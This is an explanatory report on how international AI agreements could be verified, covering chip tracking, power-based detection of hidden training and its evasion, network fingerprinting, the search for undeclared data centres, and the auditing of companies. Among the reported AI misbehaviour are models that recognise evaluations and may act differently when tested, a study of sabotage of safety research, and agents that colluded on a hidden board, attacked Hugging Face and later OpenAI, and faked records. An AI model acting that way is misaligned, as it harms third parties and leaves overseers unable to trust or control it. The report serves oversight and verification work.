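Such features have a poor record. In 2020 researchers, one of them a graduate student working on a laptop, broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

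Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposes that it may be enough if tampering with a chip leaves marks that inspectors can find later, like a broken seal at a nuclear plant. This standard is more realistic than requiring a chip nobody can break into, because a state with a specialist laboratory can probably defeat any single chip, though doing the same to thousands would be hugely expensive. The standard doesn't help if someone has built a back door into every chip during design or manufacture, which Ansari regards as the more serious danger from states.

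### Measuring power from outside

Chips report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that passes the readings on and could replay old ones. A sensor outside the chip avoids much of this problem, because the inspectors can own the sensor.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their detector distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip regularly stops to update the weights, which changes the current in a distinctive way.

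They then disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, a strengthened detector caught at least 99% of cases without having seen that disguise before. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, rising to at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at the weight updates. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. A developer whose secret training runs at half speed needs twice as many chips or twice as long, and either gives inspectors a better chance of catching it.

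Designers of this type of detector have to anticipate what cheating looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a monitor that learns only the declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false alarm rate on a busy chip is still uncertain.

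The monitor can't distinguish a violation from an innocent job that somebody forgot to declare, so an alarm would prompt an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation. The monitor also depends completely on the recordings used to train it. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the "declared" work, the monitor may later miss hidden training, with no sign that it is failing. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor on work they know is forbidden.

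Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. The results are promising for a first attempt, but they don't yet show that the method works on a cluster that serves many different models at once.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses is roughly the number of operations times the energy per operation, plus overheads such as cooling, and the operator influences the energy per operation. If a declared job might legitimately need between 100 and 150 units of energy, a company that completes it with 100 can use the other 50 for hidden work and still appear honest.

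In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden work a power reading could miss on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The theoretical maximum was 116% of the chip's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. A schedule they designed to evade detection hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity.

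Under the tightest restrictions considered, which include re-running the declared work to measure how much energy it needs, the ceiling fell to 5.9%. This is the best argument for combining the two methods, because comparing that measurement with the meter reading shows how much energy use is left unexplained. But in a data centre with 10,000 chips, 5.9% is still the work of about 590 chips.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

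*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes putting the checks on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, because a hidden computation is of little use to a company that can't get the result out of the building.

Every message would pass through a gateway, which would hash the contents and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stored the messages. The verifier would later pick some of the hashes, and the operator would have to produce the matching messages in a secure facility and rerun the computations that produced them. If the declared model gives the same answers to the same questions, the hashes will match. After enough successful checks, the verifier could be fairly confident that the data centre had little capacity left for anything else.

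Normally the operator and the verifier would both have to trust the processor in such a gateway, and each would worry that the other had hidden a back door in it. The design avoids this with optical splitters, simple glass parts that divide the light in a fibre. Each side receives a copy of the same signal and checks the other's equipment against it. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator hasn't altered them.

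Ordinary network messages also need some random numbers, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. So each side's device commits to a number before it receives the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so that neither side can choose the result. The gateway also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

Hashes protect long messages better than short ones. If each hash covered a single word, the verifier could compute the hashes of all likely words and look up which word matched. Cankaya and colleagues propose to prevent this by hashing at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) together.

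The most serious weakness is that an operator could try to hide information in the model's answers. When a verifier repeats the model's work on other chips, the results can differ slightly for innocent reasons, and hidden information could pass as one of these differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this and reportedly slows its models very little, so the problem may be solvable. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the cables, and inspectors would have to guard the building to ensure this.

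Nobody has built the gateway yet. In the paper, a software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. However, the parts exist, and stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

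The operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. That figure excludes servers, electricity and backups, but it assumes extremely wasteful storage, so the real cost could well be lower.

### Which methods are ready?

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related methods by readiness in April 2026. The table shows the ones that matter most for declared chips.

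| Readiness | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Usable now | Cloud companies' usage records, rough power monitoring, recognising training when the operator cooperates, physical inspection |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognising training when the operator may be cheating, identity checks on cloud customers, certificates from existing chip security features |
| No working prototype, and often needs new hardware | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters in the chip, certificates that would withstand a hostile state, reliable checks of training transcripts, a sealed processor that watches the AI chip |
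| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments supply a digital key |

Several of the methods most useful to a treaty are in the third row. For example, H100s already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the operator can access them through the firmware. Shavit's design is also in the third row, three years after its publication.

The power experiments came after this assessment. In April, Ansari found no systematic test of whether training detectors withstand deliberate evasion. By late November there were several, so that method has advanced, though it is still a laboratory prototype.

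New chip features would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If chip makers started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Devices outside the chip could arrive sooner, because technicians can add some of them to existing equipment. But the most precise version needs a sensor for every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. A sensor for each rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

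### What chip makers and cloud companies would have to do

Chip makers would have more of the technical work. Under Shavit's design, each chip needs a permanent identity number and must run only firmware that its maker has signed. The maker would sign only versions that keep the required records, and would have to stop operators from reinstalling older versions. Nvidia has done something similar commercially, using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips.

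Foreign governments would also want to check for back doors, so chip makers would have to open up at least the security part of their designs. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have taken a first step by agreeing to build in a shared open design called Caliptra. Baker and colleagues found that chip companies rarely bring in leading outside experts to attack their products, and that better security can mean slower chips or later releases. A rule that applied to every maker would at least keep careful companies from losing sales to less careful ones.

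Cloud companies already record much of what a regulator would want, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. They would also have to verify who their customers are, add up each one's use and report anyone approaching a threshold. Because a customer could split a large run among several providers, the companies would have to share this information with each other. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply, and classes them as new and relatively invasive.

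When a violation is discovered, a government has to work out whether the customer or the cloud company is responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations, because a company that should have noticed a violation but didn't report it was probably involved. This requirement, like the data centre licence that Trager and colleagues propose, helps less when the developer owns the data centre.

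Owners would also have to keep transcripts or messages for as long as the agreement required, and let inspectors install sensors. Keeping messages would create a privacy problem even if the verifier saw only hashes, because a year's worth of everything a chatbot told its users would be very attractive to thieves and the police.

Companies could start trial inspections without a treaty. Shavit suggests that they also publish hashes of the transcripts from their large training runs and help one another check them. A company that did so could still train another model in secret, but the exercise would show whether the transcript checks are practical.

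## How can undeclared AI chips and data centres be found?

The checks on transcripts, power cables and network traffic work only at known data centres, so they would miss a model trained in an undeclared building. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, splits the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks:

- Track new chips, so that each one goes from the factory to a monitored facility.
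- Find existing chips that nobody has declared.
- Keep the chips in monitored facilities within the rules.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for undeclared chips will fail before tracking or monitoring does. Tracking and monitoring deal with chips one at a time, so they work in much the same way for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand. Searching gets harder as data centres get smaller, because they give off weaker signals and resemble many more ordinary buildings. Governments also can't switch off a site they haven't found, whereas if tracking or monitoring fails, they can still halt production at a known factory or cut the power to a known data centre.

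### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the leading AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

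Inspectors at these factories could record each chip's identity and track it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The parties would normally refuse any transfer to a buyer outside the system. Inspectors could also compare the memory makers' shipments with the number of finished chips, since a large gap would suggest under-reporting.

Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be enough today, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, and notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

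The main complication is that inspectors at TSMC and ASML would miss much of China's chip production. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Huawei relies heavily on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which has made Huawei's chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. China would therefore have to admit inspectors to its own factories as well.

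Good tracking would also make hidden chips easier to find. Inspectors would only have to look for chips sold before the agreement, and the owner of a hidden cluster could not easily expand it or replace broken parts. But a government that expects an agreement has a reason to stockpile chips first, as Barnett warns.

### Counting the chips that already exist

A search can start with sales records. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Tracing is easier because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

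Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers grouped together in the data, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to reduce the unexplained total to around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a month.

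The accounts are also less precise than figures with decimal places would imply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports, so a "traced" chip has a probable owner, but its location may be unknown. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its category of "other" owners by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as the supposed limit on a hidden cluster.

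The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the smuggling that followed is a practical test of how well outsiders can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. In one case, a Singaporean cloud company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

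The estimate assumes that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. If treaty inspectors had the same chance of catching a violation, the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain to deter cheating. Inspectors might do better, because a treaty would oblige the Chinese government to help stop the trade, whereas selling these chips is currently legal inside China.

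Comparing two countries' customs records can expose some undeclared chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The OPCW makes the same kind of comparison for scheduled chemicals. The method works only after the goods have crossed the border, and it doesn't reveal which building they went to.

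Epoch AI has also tried to find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had located 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, its database covered an estimated 46% of global AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, so many of the missing chips are probably in places that nobody has searched thoroughly. This is still impressive for a group that relies mostly on public records and commercial satellite images, although few of the owners were trying to hide their sites.

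### What satellites can see

Analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It then confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

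Cooling equipment also gives a clue to a site's size. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

The signs become less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Detection if nobody hides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
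| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers beside a fairly small building | Mostly possible by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive outward sign |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a group of towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building is suspicious.

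The evidence for a 10 MW detection threshold is weak. It comes mainly from one open-source program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it is unclear where in that range detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods.

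Some larger sites are also hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities. Its case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee found discrepancies between companies' announcements and the images. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz have argued that images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building, so inspectors would still have to go inside.

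False alarms also make small sites hard to find. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, inspectors in a country with a million commercial buildings would have a thousand false leads to check, perhaps to find one real site. The list is much shorter for large sites. One 2023 study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

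### When the owner is hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A government might put such a cluster underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

Electricity records could reveal some undeclared data centres, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so they could be mistaken for data centres. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. The method also requires help from the electricity company, and it fails if the site generates its own power.

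*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state could therefore power a large cluster without using the public grid. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, and at that rate, chips made five years later would need about a tenth of the power for the same work.

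Sensors on the ground can pick up the vibration of a data centre's fans and compressors, even if the site is underground. But someone has to place the sensors nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. The owner may also be able to dampen the vibration.

Construction is often easier to detect than operation, and underwater data centres are an extreme example. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and a Chinese company operates commercial modules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the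 run 419 times in 54 days. Common network repairs require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand.

Teague and colleagues think satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be much easier to spot. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Inspectors could watch the shipyards and follow the cable ships. They consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely hiding places.

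### What could a hidden cluster train?

If each chip has a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and averages 40% of it, as in the earlier calculations, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. The table gives the times for other cluster sizes and computing totals.

| Hidden chips | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
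| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

These times may be too long. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process at about twice the speed used in the calculation. That could roughly halve every time in the table.

The lower a treaty's compute ceiling, the smaller the sites that inspectors must be able to find. If the ceiling is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, inspectors mainly need to find clusters approaching 100,000 chips, which are difficult to hide. If it is 10<sup>24</sup>, a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it within a month, and the building might look like a supermarket from above. A low ceiling leaves a larger margin of safety if everybody obeys it, but it makes cheating much harder to detect.

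### Why the search gets harder every year

As algorithms improve, a compute ceiling that is safe today may have to come down, and estimates of the pace vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found training efficiency improving about two- to sixfold a year. Barnett, writing in August 2026, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much capability rose each year for a fixed amount of training compute. Its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale.

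Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today. A container with 100 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, nearly 800 times too little. The required compute would fall to the container's level in:

- almost ten years, if it halves each year
- about six years, if it falls threefold each year
- less than two years, if it falls sixtyfold each year.

The fastest of these estimates would leave governments very little time, since inspectors have no good way to find a container from outside.

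However, small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more at larger scales. If so, the published averages overstate the gains available to someone with a few hundred chips. Basing a treaty on this finding would be risky, because it covers only a few years and depends partly on extrapolation.

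Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that small sites could together exceed legal compute thresholds, though at extra cost and with falling efficiency. Rahman recommends countering this with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on a cluster's memory. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic between sites, but accepts that a competent adversary might disguise it. Governments could also require owners to register smaller clusters.

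Distributed training still lags well behind the frontier. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, and warns that if the method keeps improving, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training. The sceptic Milton Mueller argues that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection is strongest against a permanent ban, since an agreement meant to last a few years could still work while large training runs need large sites.

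Finished models are much harder to contain. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte. If a dangerous model already exists, inspectors would have to look for clusters far smaller than satellites can find. This is a strong reason to prevent anyone from training such a model.

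### Whistleblowers and spies

A large hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, chip suppliers and technicians, and any of them might reveal it, even if the site looks ordinary from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that whistleblower schemes, interviews and spying should focus on AI developers, data centres and chip producers.

Human sources also become less useful as sites shrink, because fewer people know about them. The recruitment of frontier researchers may remain a better clue. Barnett argues that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret project without anyone noticing. This clue would be less helpful for finding a project that used published methods or had AI systems do most of the research.

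National intelligence agencies can search without the other side's permission. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had declared to the IAEA only days earlier. Their agencies had been watching the plant for years, and it was not yet operating. Agencies also make mistakes, as US agencies did about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and other states struggle to check their findings, as Baker and colleagues note.

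A treaty could let inspectors follow up such a tip with a visit, but Barnett notes that even a state that honestly tracks all its own chips may be unwilling to open its military data centres. A state that refused might be hiding a forbidden training run or only protecting ordinary military secrets, and satellite images of the building would not show which.

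## How can safety practices inside companies be checked?

Many promises in AI agreements concern conduct inside companies, such as running safety tests. Skipping a test does not lower a data centre's electricity use or show up in satellite images, and it often leaves no trace in chip records. The evidence is in the company's files and in what its staff know.

| Practice | Evidence | Who holds it | What an outsider needs |
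| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before use | Test results, and transcripts of what the model did | The developer and any outside testers | The version the company will use, enough time, and the raw transcripts |
| Security of model weights | Access logs, network designs, results of staged break-ins | The company's security team | The logs, and permission to attempt a break-in |
| Internal deployment | Records of what AI agents did for staff, and alarms from monitoring systems | The developer | A sample that the outsider chooses, and proof that the monitors cover every use |
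| Limits on research | Code, experiment logs, research plans | Researchers and their managers | The code, the training runs, and staff who can speak freely |

The security of model weights is the hardest of these practices to confirm. Logs can show who had permission to open the files, and a staged break-in can show that one route is closed, but neither can rule out that an intelligence agency has a copy. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Inspectors can realistically check only whether a company takes precautions.

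### Documents and short tests

A document audit is the least intrusive check. The auditor reads the company's argument that its models are safe enough, asks for the evidence behind it and judges whether the conclusion follows. In a 2025 pilot audit of Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Such audits can produce results that the company doesn't welcome. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research, and expected the company to revise the public version. But an auditor who relies on the company for documents may never learn about a document the company left out.

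AI security institutes and private testers run the model themselves, so they get evidence that the company did not write, but they usually have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the UK institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days and could see its written reasoning on two of those days.

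The company may also control what testers publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and gave access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. An institute with government security clearances may see more, but it too depends on what the company offers unless a law requires the company to give access.

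Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use. The risk also depends on procedures, such as how staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm, and testing the model will not reveal those.

### When a model recognises the test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves much the same way when it isn't being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

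Suppose testers run 300 trials of a model and see no misbehaviour. If the model never suspected a test, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time in such situations. But if it suspected a test in 96% of the trials, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 12 trials are informative. The testers can then be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 22% of the time when it does not suspect a test.

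That is the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave normally. The real loss of evidence is probably smaller, but the testers can't tell how much smaller from the same trials. Apollo Research had this problem with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned being tested much more often, in one case writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident in the good result.

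Counting such remarks isn't enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They studied whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so.

Misbehaviour in a test is still a serious warning, whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. A clean result needs to be backed up by records of the model's ordinary work, which only the company has.

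### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

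OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they concealed it. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check whether the set was complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

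This comparison of two records is probably the most useful part of the investigation for treaty designers, because it tests a company's disclosure without assuming the company is honest. It worked here because the message board was a separate record. The wider access also changed the findings. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

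The investigation had large gaps. Its scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that people overlooked for some time. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that the hacking agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small.

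According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators had interviews and nearly complete transcripts.

OpenAI could also redact almost any non-public information. METR reported that, apart from the cases it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It stands by those conclusions, but said that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Any investigator who depends on being invited back will feel the same pressure, and a legal right of access would remove much of it.

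### Evaluators who stay

In September, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. They would have continuing access much like an employee's, and would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and the results. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto publication, but it can require redactions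 in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, a reason that could cover much of what an AI company does.

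On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is a good sign for the arrangement, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. That may be acceptable to the American public, but it would not satisfy a Chinese official who suspects that METR and Anthropic are on the same side.

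OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

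OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its promise under the White House accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of that pledge.

Both companies could end these arrangements at any time. Amodei proposed in November that legislation require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, which would at least make it harder for a company to dismiss its evaluators after an unfavorable report.

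### What staff can reveal

Interviews can help investigators understand documents or find contradictions. During the OpenAI investigation, METR and its partner spoke in some depth with nine researchers and found them forthcoming. But the researchers' company had invited the questions, and an engineer on a forbidden project would have much more to lose.

International inspectors would have some precedent for interviewing researchers at AI companies. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could attend to prevent misconduct. The official's presence would protect the researcher from foreign pressure but make it riskier for the researcher to accuse their own government.

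Whistleblowers are the only source that can expose a violation when nobody else knows where to look. Scher suggests rewarding them on the model of a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 and protects people from retaliation. For someone in a secret state project, Scher also suggests possible asylum for the whole family.

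A whistleblower's report can be strong evidence of a violation, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence of compliance, because staff may not know which work is forbidden, and everyone on a small team may believe in the project.

### Verifying limits on research

Scher, who led the work on the draft halt agreement, collected 28 ways to verify or support its restrictions on research, but did not decide which research it should forbid.

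| Target | Mechanisms | What they could establish | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers, spying on known suspects, searches for unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, lie detection, sting operations, orders from leaders to comply | That a secret project exists | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, secure workplaces, registered research plans, review before publication, records on request, signed statements, staff training, tests of models, checks on chip design tools and chip factories | That the work inspectors can see follows the rules | Skilled staff may evade monitoring or work elsewhere |
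| Declared chips (5) | Reviews of training methods and training data, monitoring of models' answers, monitoring of experiments, approved models only | That these chips do no forbidden research | No evidence about unmonitored chips |
| Spread of knowledge and models (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research, preventing its spread, protecting algorithms and data | That a secret project would start further behind | No continuing evidence that the project has stalled |

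Some of the mechanisms for declared organisations would mainly prevent honest mistakes. If researchers have to register their plans, inspectors can stop a project that nobody realised was forbidden, and anyone who evades registration can no longer use ignorance as an excuse. Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions are cheap, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

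Auditors based inside companies would provide stronger evidence than records supplied on request, though companies would like them less. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. AI could review all of a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to confirm that the review covered all the code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the reviewing AI.

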